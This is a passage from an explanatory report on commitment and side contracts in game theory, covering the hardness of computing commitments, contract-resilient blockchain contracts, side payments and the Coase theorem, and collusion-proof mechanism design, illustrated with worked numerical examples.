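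NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, and no known method solves every case of one quickly. With one contract and hidden moves, a computer can quickly check how much a proposed cut earns the signer. To show that finding a good cut is hard, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach build games that imitate logical circuits, so that the signer gets a payoff of 1 only by finding inputs that make the circuit's output true.

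The signer's cut sets the circuit's inputs. If an input appears in several places, those points belong to one information set, so the signer must give it the same value at each. Two other players, A and B, reproduce the circuit's gates by acting in their own interest. Each gate has two inputs and gives "false" only when both are true. At each gate, A can stop the game with "true" or pass the move to B, who can stop it with "false" or enter either input's branch. B prefers entering a false branch to stopping, and stopping to entering a true branch. If either input is false, A expects B to enter a false branch, which A likes less than stopping, so A stops with "true". If both inputs are true, A expects B to stop with "false", which A prefers to stopping with "true", so A passes.

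Each further contract adds another layer. The first signer needs a cut that works for every cut the second could make, given the third signer's best reply, and so on. The kth level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems with k such layers. PSPACE contains all of these levels, and is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. For games without hidden moves, the proof of PSPACE-hardness uses a puzzle in which players take turns colouring a network so that no two neighbours match.

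The conjecture about three contracts still appears to be open. The problem is in NP because the two-contract algorithm can check any proposed cut for the first signer, but nobody seems to have proved it NP-complete or found a fast algorithm. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) shows how to find the best commitments efficiently when three players sign in turn, can promise payments as well as actions, and do not randomize. This result does not settle the conjecture because the first player cannot make a commitment depend on what the later players sign, and that dependence makes the conjectured problem difficult.

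These hardness results concern the worst case in large trees, so they do little to protect a small game like the client's, where a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find the attack. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) also notes that practical methods for finding one player's best commitment cover more games than the methods proven to be fast.

### Contract-resilient games

A game is contract-resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when its players can sign contracts, in any order. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game k-resilient if this holds for every group of k players and every order within the group. They require every order because, they argue in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), the blockchain determines the order of the contracts, and that order may be random.

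Neither the coin game nor the original trust game is even 1-resilient, but in the trust game contracts leave both players better off. A lack of resilience therefore means only that an analysis without contracts predicts the wrong outcome. The client's contract with the two cloud providers is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, because no single side contract changes the outcome, but a pair does.

For two players who see all earlier moves, testing resilience is easy. The algorithm runs twice, once for each order of signing, and both runs must return the original equilibrium. With more than two players and hidden moves, testing even 1-resilience is NP-hard.

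A game that is resilient to k contracts is also resilient to any smaller number. With two players, suppose only player 1 can sign a contract. Player 2 still responds as well as possible and so gets at least their security level, which means player 1 could force the same ending if player 2 could sign afterwards. Any attack that succeeds with one contract therefore has a counterpart with two, so a game resilient to two contracts is also resilient to one. Landis and Schwartzbach proved only this case in their paper on side contracts and left larger numbers open, then gave a general proof in the later paper. For simplicity, that proof assumes that there are no ties and that the attack relies on threatening a single player.

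Landis and Schwartzbach use a three-player game to show that whether an extra contract lets someone block an attack depends on when the extra player signs. In the version below, the payoffs for A, B and C rank the endings from 1 to 4. A moves first and goes either left, which gives C the next choice, or right, which gives it to B.

| A's move | Next choice | Payoffs (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | C goes left | (2, 3, 2) |
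| Left | C goes right | (1, 1, 3) |
| Right | B goes left | (3, 4, 4) |
| Right | B goes right | (4, 2, 1) |

Without contracts, A goes right and B goes left, giving payoffs of (3, 4, 4), and no single contract changes this. But if A signs first and B second, A can commit to going left unless B commits not to go left. If B refused, C would go right and B would get 1. B gets 2 by complying, so B complies and the payoffs are (4, 2, 1). C's payoff drops from 4, its best, to 1, its worst, even though C signed nothing and nobody threatened C.

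C can prevent this by signing before A and giving up the option of going right. A's threat would then leave B with 3, which is better than the 2 B gets by complying, so B would refuse and the original outcome would return. If C signs last, B has already decided whether to comply, and C does better by going right if A is going to go left. B foresees that C will not help and gives in.

### Two contracts for online sales

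Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two published smart contracts that let strangers trade over a blockchain. Both hold the buyer's money until the sale is complete, and both make an honest sale the equilibrium when nobody can sign any other contract. In this example, the price is 10, the item is worth 15 to the buyer and 6 to the seller, and the seller's payoff is listed first.

The first contract, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. The seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item. The buyer pays the price into the contract, and each side also locks up a deposit, here 4. The seller then submits the right item or a wrong one, and the buyer accepts it or disputes it. In a dispute, the contract checks the item against the fingerprint and returns the deposit only to the side that was in the right.

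| Seller submits | Buyer accepts | Buyer disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | (4, 5) | (4, 1) |
| Wrong item | (10, −10) | (−4, 0) |

The buyer would accept the right item and dispute a wrong one, so the seller submits the right item and the result is (4, 5). Now suppose both can sign contracts and the seller signs first. The seller commits to submitting a wrong item unless the buyer has committed to disputing the right one. The buyer gets 1 by complying and 0 by refusing, so it files a false dispute and loses the deposit.

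The seller gains nothing from this, because it gets 4 with or without the dispute. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that when two actions pay them the same, they choose the one that is worse for others. Without that assumption, the honest sale is also an equilibrium, but the contract still fails their test because the false dispute remains one. A seller who could demand money for dropping the threat would have a stronger motive.

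The attack also requires the buyer to be able to sign a contract. Otherwise, the buyer would accept the right item once it arrived, whatever the seller threatened. In this simplified version, a deposit above the buyer's gain of 5 from the trade also prevents the attack, because complying would leave the buyer with less than 0. In the original contract, the seller can also submit garbage, and that option makes the threat work for any deposit.

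The second contract, by Schwartzbach, also covers goods that a program cannot inspect. The buyer pays the price into the program and the seller sends the item separately. If the buyer disputes delivery, the buyer adds a deposit, and the seller can either give up or contest the dispute with an equal deposit. An arbiter decides contested disputes and sometimes makes mistakes. With deposits of 10 and an error rate of 10 per cent, the average payoffs are:

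| Seller | Buyer accepts | Buyer disputes, seller contests | Buyer disputes, seller gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the item | (4, 5) | (2, −3) | (−6, 15) |
| Does not send it | (10, −10) | (−8, −2) | (0, 0) |

If the seller signs first, the best outcome the seller can force is the honest sale. The seller's worst threat is to keep the item and contest any dispute, which would leave the buyer with −2. This threat cannot force the buyer to falsely dispute an item that arrived, because doing so would leave the buyer with −3. The seller would not want a false dispute anyway, since the arbiter's possible error reduces the seller's payoff from 4 to 2.

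If the buyer signs first, the seller can secure at least 2. Among the endings that give the seller at least that much, the buyer also prefers the honest sale. The second contract is therefore resilient whichever player signs first. If the arbiter never made mistakes, the contract would have only one of its two protections, because the seller would lose nothing from a false dispute.

### What the model leaves out

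Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach assume that players do not randomize, which excludes some of the most useful commitments. A client who called the arbiter on 13 per cent of matching answers would deter the cloud providers from colluding, at an average cost of 3.25 per job. A cut can only make the client call the arbiter every time, which costs 25, or never. A program with access to public random numbers could carry out the random checks. But when random commitments are allowed, finding the signer's best commitment becomes NP-complete with one contract, two players and no hidden moves.

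Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a player forced to commit to a definite action, and so unable to randomize, can do worse than in an equilibrium of the original game. In matching pennies, for instance, a player who has to announce heads or tails first always loses. Signing first never hurts in Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model because a player with a contract move is free to sign nothing.

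A cut doesn't move money between players, so it can't reward someone for cooperating or compensate them for a loss. The order of signing also matters when players promise payments instead of giving up actions. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) finds that it affects their total welfare.

A contract can remove only the actions its enforcer controls. The cloud providers could let a program submit their answers, but no program could stop one of them from writing to the client from an anonymous account. Contract moves would therefore let the providers cheat without collusion deposits under the client's first contract. If the client offered a reward for reporting, however, they would still need a penalty to remove the temptation to report.

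Finally, the model assumes that all contracts are public. Landis and Schwartzbach discuss the letters in which each new British prime minister tells the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government. The letters are secret, so an order to retaliate deters nobody unless potential attackers learn of it or guess it. In the coin game, if player 2 did not know about player 1's contract, player 2 would keep the coin and start a war.

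Secrecy can also protect the second signer, because the first signer's program must detect a signature to carry out a threat that depends on what somebody signs. A designer trying to prevent retaliation contracts faces the same problem. In the ten-member example, colluding under a retaliation contract would be unprofitable if anyone who signed one lost their deposit with the designer. To apply this rule, the designer would have to find the contract and identify the people behind the accounts that signed it.

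## Do side payments lead the players to an efficient outcome?

An outcome is efficient here if no other outcome gives the players a larger total payoff. Many economists expect players to reach an efficient outcome if they can promise each other payments in binding contracts, because they could replace any inefficient agreement with a better one and share the gain. The idea comes from a 1960 article by Ronald Coase, and George Stigler named it the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. The usual version assumes clear property rights, full information and contracts that cost nothing to write and enforce. Medema (2020) notes that even stating the theorem is problematic, and that economists dispute its relevance to real problems.

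Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, gives numbers for Coase's example of a steel mill whose production harms a laundry. At full output the mill earns 1 and the laundry earns nothing. At half output the mill earns 0.75 and the laundry 0.5, so the total rises from 1 to 1.25. The laundry can promise the mill 0.25 for halving its output and keep the other 0.25. One promise is enough here because only the mill's choice matters. The problem is harder when both players make choices and can make promises.

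### Promises made before play

Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version published in 2005) adds a stage before a game in which all players simultaneously promise payments to one another that depend on the actions everyone takes. A promise binds the player who makes it, and the recipient does not have to sign. The players then see all the promises and choose their actions.

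In the paper's main example, two players each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, the second is worth another 3, and contributing costs 5. Without promises, neither contributes, although each would get 2 if both did.

The Coasean solution is for each player to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. This removes the gain from free-riding, so both contributing becomes an equilibrium. The two payments cancel out, and each player still ends with 2. But player 1 can do better by instead promising to pay 1.1 to player 2 for every contribution that either of them makes.

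| Who contributes | No promises | Each promises 2 for the other's contribution | Player 1 switches to 1.1 for every contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1.8, 2.2) |
| Only player 1 | (−1, 4) | (1, 2) | (−0.1, 3.1) |
| Only player 2 | (4, −1) | (2, 1) | (2.9, 0.1) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the last column, player 1 does better by not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then contributes, because a payoff of 0.1 is better than 0. Player 1 has raised their own payoff from 2 to 2.9, but the total payoff has fallen from 4 to 3.

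Player 1's payment to player 2 for player 1's own contribution offsets part of the 2 that player 2 has offered for it. If player 1 promised 1.1 only for player 2's contribution, there would be a second equilibrium in which player 1 contributes alone and gets 1.

Player 2 has the same temptation, so the pair of Coasean promises is not an equilibrium of the promise stage, and neither is any other definite pair of promises. In every equilibrium, the players randomize over what to promise, and the outcome is inefficient. Earlier economists had found that promises to match each other's contributions lead to efficiency. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the difference to the earlier models, which let player 1 pay player 2 only for player 2's own contribution.

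### Solo payoffs

A player's solo payoff is the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. If a promise leaves several equilibria in the game that follows, the solo payoff is based on the one that is worst for the player who made the promise. In the example, player 1 acting alone would promise to pay player 2 slightly more than 1 for contributing, contribute nothing and end with slightly less than 3. Player 1's solo payoff is the limit, 3, and player 2's is the same.

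With two players, an outcome can be part of an equilibrium only if each player gets at least their solo payoff after all payments. If player 1 would get less, they could cancel player 2's promises by promising to return every sum player 2 has promised, and then add the promises they would have made alone. Here the solo payoffs add up to 6 but the efficient total is only 4, so no division of that total can give both players their solo payoffs.

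Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the result. Suppose both players get 3 if both contribute and 1 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets 0 and the free-rider gets 4. Without promises, free-riding is still each player's best action. The solo payoffs are still 3 each, but the efficient total is now 6, just enough to cover them, and Jackson and Wilkie show that both players can contribute in equilibrium. The efficient total in the trust game also covers the solo payoffs, which are 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Player 2 can promise to pay player 1 for any breach, so (2, 2) is an equilibrium outcome.

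Promises can also destroy an efficient equilibrium. In another of the paper's games, each player has three actions. The payoffs are (2, 2) if both choose their first action, (3, 0) if both choose their second, (0, 3) if both choose their third, and zero otherwise. Without promises, (2, 2) is an equilibrium. But player 1, acting alone, could promise a large payment for using any action except the second, plus a small reward to player 2 for also choosing the second, and get almost 3. Player 2 could do the same with the third action. Since the solo payoffs again add up to 6, the efficient equilibrium does not survive.

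An equilibrium of the original game survives when players can promise side payments if each player gets at least their solo payoff. Other outcomes must meet a stricter condition, because the promises one player makes to support them may give the other player new opportunities. Jackson and Wilkie therefore calculate a modified solo payoff for each player, with the other player's smallest necessary promises already in force.

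They argue that it matters little whether the players announce their promises at the same time. As long as each player can respond to the other's latest promise, each can still cancel it and secure the solo payoff. If one of them cannot respond, the situation resembles a Stackelberg game.

### Why a third player helps

With three or more players, a player can make a promise that no other player can afford to cancel alone. Suppose player 1 promises to pay 10 to each of two other players if player 1 fails to contribute. To release player 1, player 2 would have to pay 20 but would receive only 10. In a two-player game, player 2 could cancel the promise at no net cost by returning the 10.

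Jackson and Wilkie use such promises to prove that any combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome if it leaves every player at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. The third player can be a bondholder who has no actions and only receives payments. Adding one lets the two contributors reach (2, 2). The bondholder has the same role as an outsider who keeps a forfeited deposit.

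This makes efficiency possible but doesn't guarantee it, because every equilibrium of the original game survives, including the one in which nobody contributes. The result also depends on players changing their promises one at a time. If player 2 and the bondholder acted together, they could cancel player 1's promise without losing anything, and the problem of the two-player game would return.

### Offers that need consent

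Jackson and Wilkie let players pay each other without the recipient's consent, so one natural remedy is to let recipients refuse. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, finds that a simple right of refusal does not help in the contribution game. For both players to contribute, player 2 must have agreed to accept money from player 1 if player 1 fails to contribute, since the prospect of paying deters player 1. Player 1 can exploit this agreement by refusing everything player 2 offers and promising to pay 1.5 if player 1 does not contribute. Player 2 then contributes alone, and player 1 gets 2.5.

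Refusal works if it can depend on what the others have promised. In Yamada's solution, each player accepts payments only if everybody has made exactly the agreed promises, and no promise takes effect unless everybody accepts. If a player makes a different promise, all the promises are void and the original game is played without them. Any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium for any number of players, provided that payments can leave each player at least as well off as in some equilibrium of the original game. If nobody's final payoff is negative, this holds even when players can promise no more than they earn from the game. The contribution game satisfies that limit, because a free-rider earns 4 and a payment of 2 is enough to remove the temptation to free-ride.

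*Alternate contracts for side payments* concludes that when two players take turns making binding offers, more efficient outcomes of a certain type remain equilibria than when they make offers simultaneously.

Okada goes further and requires unanimous consent to one complete contract. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a contract, which becomes binding if everyone accepts. If anyone refuses, the talks either continue or, with a small probability, break down and leave the players with the original game. Suppose that in the contribution game each player is equally likely to propose and the chance of breakdown is 10 per cent. A player who refuses can expect 2 if talks continue and nothing if they break down, or 1.8 on average. The proposer therefore offers 1.8 and keeps 2.2, and both players contribute.

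The right to propose determines how the players divide the gain. If player 1 makes three quarters of the proposals, player 1 gets 3 on average and player 2 gets 1. Okada's procedure also changes how the mill and the laundry divide their gain of 0.25. The laundry keeps all of it when it can make a unilateral promise, but the two share it equally when both must consent and each is equally likely to propose.

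A unanimous contract leads to an efficient outcome in this model partly because the players cannot add private promises afterwards. Jackson and Wilkie warn that a player who has signed an efficient contract may want to undo part of it with a new unilateral offer. They suggest a clause that forbids any further contracts between the parties.

### Players who stay out of the negotiations

Players who can refuse to sign a side contract may also be able to stay out of the bargaining. Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages, in which players first decide whether to take part and then only those who do bargain with each other. In their public-goods model, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient equilibrium.

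*Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with an explicit model of negotiation. Players propose contracts and then choose which to sign, and a contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it has signed. The model assumes that players will coordinate on a different equilibrium if they can and it is better for everyone. Under this assumption, the outcome is always efficient with two players but may be inefficient with more.

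In their example, as Okada presents it, four players each have 10 units of money. Each unit a player contributes returns 0.4 to each of the four, so it is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor.

| Players who negotiate | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | – | 64 |
| Three | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| Two or fewer | 10 | 10 | 40 |

If all four players negotiate, they agree to contribute everything. But a player who stays away gets 22 instead of 16, because the other three still contribute, since each unit returns 1.2 to them as a group. None of those three would also leave, because the remaining two would get back only 0.8 for each unit they contributed, so they would contribute nothing and everyone would end with 10. Three players therefore negotiate, and the four together get 6 less than the possible 64.

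Okada objects that negotiation should not end with the three-player contract, since all four players could gain by bringing the outsider in and sharing the missing 6. Splitting the 6 equally would give the outsider 23.5 and the others 13.5 each. In Okada's extended model, outsiders can join in any later round, and the players then renegotiate. Under a condition that makes larger groups worth forming, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium of the type Okada studies. If the chance of breakdown is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once.

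The disagreement depends on whether the players can renegotiate before they have to act. If they must contribute soon after the first agreement, the outsider keeps the advantage. Ellingsen and Paltseva suggest a different remedy, which is to remove some decisions from individual control. If an action requires an asset that the group owns collectively, a player cannot free-ride just by staying away. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) had earlier found that when a group can exclude outsiders from a good, some players may skip the stage at which the group provides it and negotiate for access later, which also leads to inefficient provision.

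### Chains of two-party contracts

In many industries, the players cannot all meet to sign one contract. A manufacturer signs with its own supplier but not with its partner's supplier, and neither supplier sees the other's terms. *Contractual Chains* (Watson, 2024) studies private two-party contracts between players linked in a network. Payments under a contract can depend on any player's actions, which everyone can verify, but not on other players' contracts.

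In one of Watson's examples, two technology firms want to collaborate, and each needs its own supplier to cooperate. Contracts link supplier 1 to firm 2, firm 2 to firm 3, and firm 3 to supplier 4. The efficient outcome gives the four a total of 16. Suppose they use Ellingsen and Paltseva's procedure in private, with one round for offers and one for signing. Supplier 1 could refuse to sign at the last moment and choose the action that suits it best. Supplier 4 would not know this and would still cooperate, so supplier 1 would get 9. Supplier 4 could get 9 in the same way, and each firm can get at least 2 by refusing every contract. Together, the four would need at least 22 to go along with the agreement, which is more than the 16 available.

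Watson shows that any procedure with fixed dates for commitment fails in some games of this kind. Efficiency can also be impossible under any procedure if the network is split into separate parts. If the two firms could not contract with each other, neither would pay its supplier enough to get it to cooperate, because part of the benefit would go to players in the other half.

Watson finds a procedure that always has an efficient equilibrium when the network is connected. With n players, it has n rounds for signing contracts and another n − 2 for cancelling them. Each contract has an assurance clause, which makes a party pay a large sum for each player on its own side of the network who fails to cooperate. For example, firm 2 owes firm 3 for supplier 1's failure as well as its own. A party can avoid these payments by cancelling the contract, but it then pays a smaller penalty that rises with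 each round.

These clauses make supplier 1's refusal spread along the chain:

1. Supplier 1 refuses to sign with firm 2 in the last signing round.
2. Firm 2 expects to owe firm 3 the large penalty, so it cancels their contract in the next round.
3. Firm 3 is now in the same position towards supplier 4, and cancels that contract a round later.
4. Supplier 4 no longer has a reason to cooperate, so supplier 1 gains nothing by its refusal.

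Watson's cancelled contracts also include a lottery that occasionally forces a party to deviate from the efficient action, so anyone still bound by an assurance clause has a reason to cancel in time.

The order of events matters more than the number of contracts. The players need to commit early and still be able to react to what happens elsewhere in the network, and some games require at least n − 1 rounds. The procedure also has inefficient equilibria, so the players have to coordinate on an efficient one. Watson is unsure whether the penalties would have to be larger than real courts accept. If outsiders can verify only some of the actions, the players may be unable to reach an efficient outcome even when suitable contracts exist.

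### Commitments that respond to each other

Players can sometimes reach an efficient outcome without paying each other, if each can make a commitment that depends on the other's. But such commitments can contradict each other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, so no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

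Making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment, rather than to the resulting action, avoids the contradiction. In one example, a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or go without a lawyer and play the original game. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate.

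The theorem covers every game with two players and finitely many actions. With a rich enough set of such commitments, the players can reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In the contribution game, that minimum is zero for each player, so the equilibrium payoffs include the efficient (2, 2), but also (0, 0) and many in between.

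Some games require a lottery to reach an efficient outcome. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The total is highest when only one fights, but the other player then gets less than the 2 they could get by fighting. The players can instead draw lots to decide who gives way, so that each expects 5. Each player's commitment includes a randomly chosen heads or tails. The program makes player 1 give way if the two choices match and player 2 give way if they differ, so neither player can change the odds alone.

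The commitments in this model can be very complicated, because each must specify a response to every commitment the other player might make. Gudmundsson and Hougaard avoid this by letting players respond to actions instead. In a game with two actions each, a player then has only four reaction functions. They find that with two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least the payoff they could guarantee with a single fixed action. With four or more players, every outcome, however bad, can be an equilibrium. That result assumes that players regard a set of contradictory reactions as worse than any outcome.

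To narrow the possibilities in public-goods games, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each player match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. In the four-player example, everyone contributing 10 is consistent with this rule and gives each player 16. If one player commits to contributing nothing, the others always face an average below their own contributions, so their contributions fall step by step to zero. The free-rider ends with 10 instead of the 22 that an outsider gets in Ellingsen and Paltseva's model.

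The difference is when the other three players commit. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's model, they negotiate after learning that the fourth has stayed away, and they then gain by contributing. Under the matching rule, they have already tied their contributions to the fourth player's. If the fourth contributes nothing, they would prefer to drop the rule and get 12 instead of 10, so it deters free-riding only if they cannot drop it.

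All these models assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds conditional commitments to reveal private information, and gives conditions under which players can still reach an efficient outcome.

### When efficiency for the players harms others

The total in all these results includes only the players' payoffs. Two of Jackson and Wilkie's applications concern rival firms, for which the "efficient" outcome is to act as a monopoly. Suppose two firms have no production costs and the market price is 30 minus the number of units sold. A monopoly would charge 15 and earn 225.

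If the firms compete by setting prices, they drive the price down to zero and earn nothing. With side payments, each firm can promise to pay the other 112.5 if it charges less than 15 while the other charges 15. A firm that undercut would earn almost 225, but after paying the other firm it would keep less than the 112.5 it earns when both charge 15. Both firms charging 15 is then an equilibrium. The firms gain 225 between them, and their customers lose 337.5.

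If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the monopoly agreement fails. Either firm could produce 18 units, pay its rival 36 to produce nothing, and keep 180. The solo payoffs therefore add up to at least 360, more than the 225 available. Jackson and Wilkie remark that this failure to collude is good for society.

The two cloud providers pass the test for collusion. Under the client's contract alone, each has a solo payoff of 4, the payoff from honest work, while joint cheating gives each 10. To support joint cheating, each must promise that if it sends the agreed wrong answer and the other sends the correct one, it will pay the other at least 9. With those promises, the modified solo payoff is 10, the same as each provider's payoff from joint cheating, so joint cheating is an equilibrium. Honest work is still an equilibrium too, so Dong and colleagues' colluders need a larger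 penalty to rule it out. Joint cheating raises the providers' total payoff from 8 to 20, but if a correct answer is worth 50 to the client, it lowers the total for all three parties from 38 to zero.

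## How can an outside designer write rules that side contracts cannot profitably undo?

The people who lose from collusion sometimes write the rules that the colluders play under. Economists call the rule-writer the principal and the players the agents. The principal moves first and chooses the rules by backward induction, taking into account the side contract that the agents would sign under each possible set of rules.

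### The price of silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published as an article in 1986), Tirole studied a chain made up of a principal, a supervisor who watches the work, and an agent who does it. In one example, the supervisor checks a sample of a worker's output for faults, while the principal sees only that the goods arrived. If all payments go through the principal, the principal can easily get the truth by paying the supervisor a fixed salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and cutting the worker's pay for each reported fault. But if the supervisor and the worker can secretly pay each other, they will send whichever report earns them the most together and share the money. In this extreme case, the supervisor is useless to the principal at any salary.

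How much the principal loses depends on how easily money moves between the colluders. In the model of Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, an agency can hide what it learns about a regulated firm's costs from Congress. A benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ). The loss λ covers the risk of prosecution, for instance, and the fact that favours such as entertainment are worth less to an official than cash. If silence is worth Δ to the firm, the most the agency can receive for it is Δ/(1 + λ). The rules are collusion-proof if the reward R for a true report is at least as large:

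R ≥ Δ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a town wants a bridge worth 130 to it. The only firm that can build it has a cost of 60 or 100, with equal probability, and the town doesn't know which. If the cost is 60, an inspector finds proof half the time. If it is 100, there is nothing to find. The inspector can hide proof but cannot forge it. The town pays the firm 60 when it sees proof and 100 when it doesn't, so a low-cost firm gains 40 if the inspector hides proof. With λ = 0.25, the firm can get at most 40/(1 + λ) = 32 to the inspector, so a reward of 32 for showing proof is enough to prevent the bribe.

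| Town's policy | Town's expected gain, before the inspector's salary |
|---|---|
| Pay 100 and use no inspector | 30 |
| Use an inspector who never takes bribes | 40 |
| Use a corruptible inspector and pay 32 for proof | 32 |
| Offer 60, take it or leave it | 35 |

The inspector is worth 10 to the town if honest but only 2 if open to bribes. If bribes could be transferred without loss, the town would have to pay a reward of 40 and the inspector would be worth nothing, as in Tirole's example. The town does best to offer 60 and go without the bridge when the cost is 100, because the firm then gains nothing by hiding a low cost. Laffont and Tirole conclude more generally that the principal responds to the threat of collusion by reducing what the colluders have at stake. They add that a group's power to bribe can hurt the group. Here, a low-cost firm expects a profit of 20 when the inspector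 is honest and nothing once the town responds to the possibility of a bribe.

By this test, the Traitor's contract pays too little, because reporting gains the follower 9 while the follower's silence is worth 50 to the ringleader. Raising the gain to 50 would lift the providers' combined payoff after a report from −21 to 20. They earn only 8 together by working honestly, so they would stage collusion and report it. The town avoids this problem because its inspector cannot fabricate proof. The town also pays the reward out of its own savings, whereas in the contest over retaliation deposits the reward had to come from the colluders' fines.

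The firm might also pay the inspector in advance not to look. If looking costs the inspector 2, the inspector expects to earn 14 from looking after that cost, and a low-cost firm could offer up to 16 to prevent it. The reward would have to rise from 32 to 36 to deter this deal. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, find that the principal can ignore deals made before inspection if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information.

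### Colluders who keep secrets from each other

The firm and the inspector both know what the inspector found. Negotiating a side contract is harder when each colluder knows something the other does not, which is the case that Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, analysed. They extended the analysis in Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, which appeared as an article in 2000. There a government decides how large a public facility to build for two agents and how much to tax each of them:

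1. Each agent privately learns how much the facility is worth to them.
2. The government announces how the size and the taxes will depend on the values the agents report.
3. A third party proposes a side contract, which sets the reports they will send and the payments between them.
4. If both accept, they tell the third party their values and it directs their reports. If either refuses, each reports independently.

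The third party wants to maximize the agents' total payoff but has no money of its own and cannot check what they say. The side contract must therefore give each agent a reason to tell the third party the truth, just as the government's rules must give each agent a reason to tell the government the truth.

Suppose each unit of the facility is worth 4 or 6 to an agent, x units cost x²/2, and each dollar of public money costs society $1.25 to raise. The two agents' values are both high 49 per cent of the time, both low 49 per cent of the time, and different 2 per cent of the time. Laffont and Martimort's formulas then give the following results. The last row shows limits that the government can approach as closely as it likes.

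| | Size if both values are high | Size if they differ | Size if both are low | Expected gain of a high-value agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot collude | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Colluders know each other's values | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Colluders' values are private | 12 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.3 |

Without collusion, the government gets the ideal size in every case and leaves the agents no surplus. It does this by making each agent's tax depend on the other's report. Since the values usually agree, an agent who lies will usually contradict the other agent, and the government can set taxes that punish the contradiction.

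Colluders who know each other's values can coordinate their reports to avoid the punishment. The government then has to build less when either value is low, and high-value agents keep a large gain.

When the values are private, the government can cancel the project if the reports differ and make the agent who reported a high value lose about 766. The agents' obvious response is to agree always to report low values, which would bring a high-value agent about 16 every time. The government can block this pact by adjusting the taxes slightly, so that a low-value agent loses a few cents when both report low and makes up for it when the other reports high. Low-value agents would then lose slightly by joining the pact, so they would need compensation. But if the pact pays agents for claiming a low value, high-value agents will claim one too. And when both values are low, neither agent has gained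 anything with which to pay the other.

A few cents can thus prevent a deal that would save about 780 for a pair of agents with different values, but this protection is easily lost. If the agents learned each other's values, the high-value agent could pay the other to report low. If they could sign before learning their own values, both would accept the pact, because each would expect to gain far more than a few cents. An outsider could also make the pact acceptable by contributing the few cents. The scheme also assumes that an agent can afford to lose 766 on a project that the government has cancelled.

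Private information does not always help the principal this much. Laffont and Martimort find that when the agents' values are only weakly related, colluders limit the principal just as they would if they knew each other's values. When the values are unrelated, collusion does not hurt the principal, as long as the rules may treat the two agents differently. The 1997 paper also finds that collusion can do harm when the rules must treat them alike.

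### The collusion-proofness principle

Laffont and Martimort's analysis uses the collusion-proofness principle, under which the principal needs to consider only rules that agents have no reason to undo. Suppose the agents would respond to some set of rules with a side contract. The principal could instead announce rules that handle the agents' information exactly as the original rules and the side contract would have done together. The agents would get the same payoffs and have no further use for a side contract. Collusion can still hurt the principal, because the best collusion-proof rules may be much worse for the principal than the best rules available when agents cannot collude.

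The principle holds only if the principal can do whatever the side contract does. Suppose 30 per cent of inspectors would never take a bribe, but the town cannot tell which ones. Paying every inspector 32 for proof saves the town 2 on average, while paying no reward saves it 3, because the honest inspectors report anyway. The town is therefore better off tolerating some bribery than preventing all of it, since it cannot pay the reward only to the inspectors who need it.

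Laffont and Martimort call their version "weak" because it guarantees only that honest play without a side contract is one equilibrium. When values are weakly related, the best rules also have equilibria in which one agent always claims a low value. Compared with honest play, each agent still gets as much on average, but the other agent gets less when their value is high and more when it is low. Laffont and Martimort check that no agent could gain by credibly refusing to play the honest equilibrium.

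Laffont and Martimort also restrict the government to asking the agents about their values. It could ask them what side contract they had signed, but the third party could then tell them how to answer that question too, and so on without end. The restriction stops this regress at a point that favours the colluders.

### Two judges

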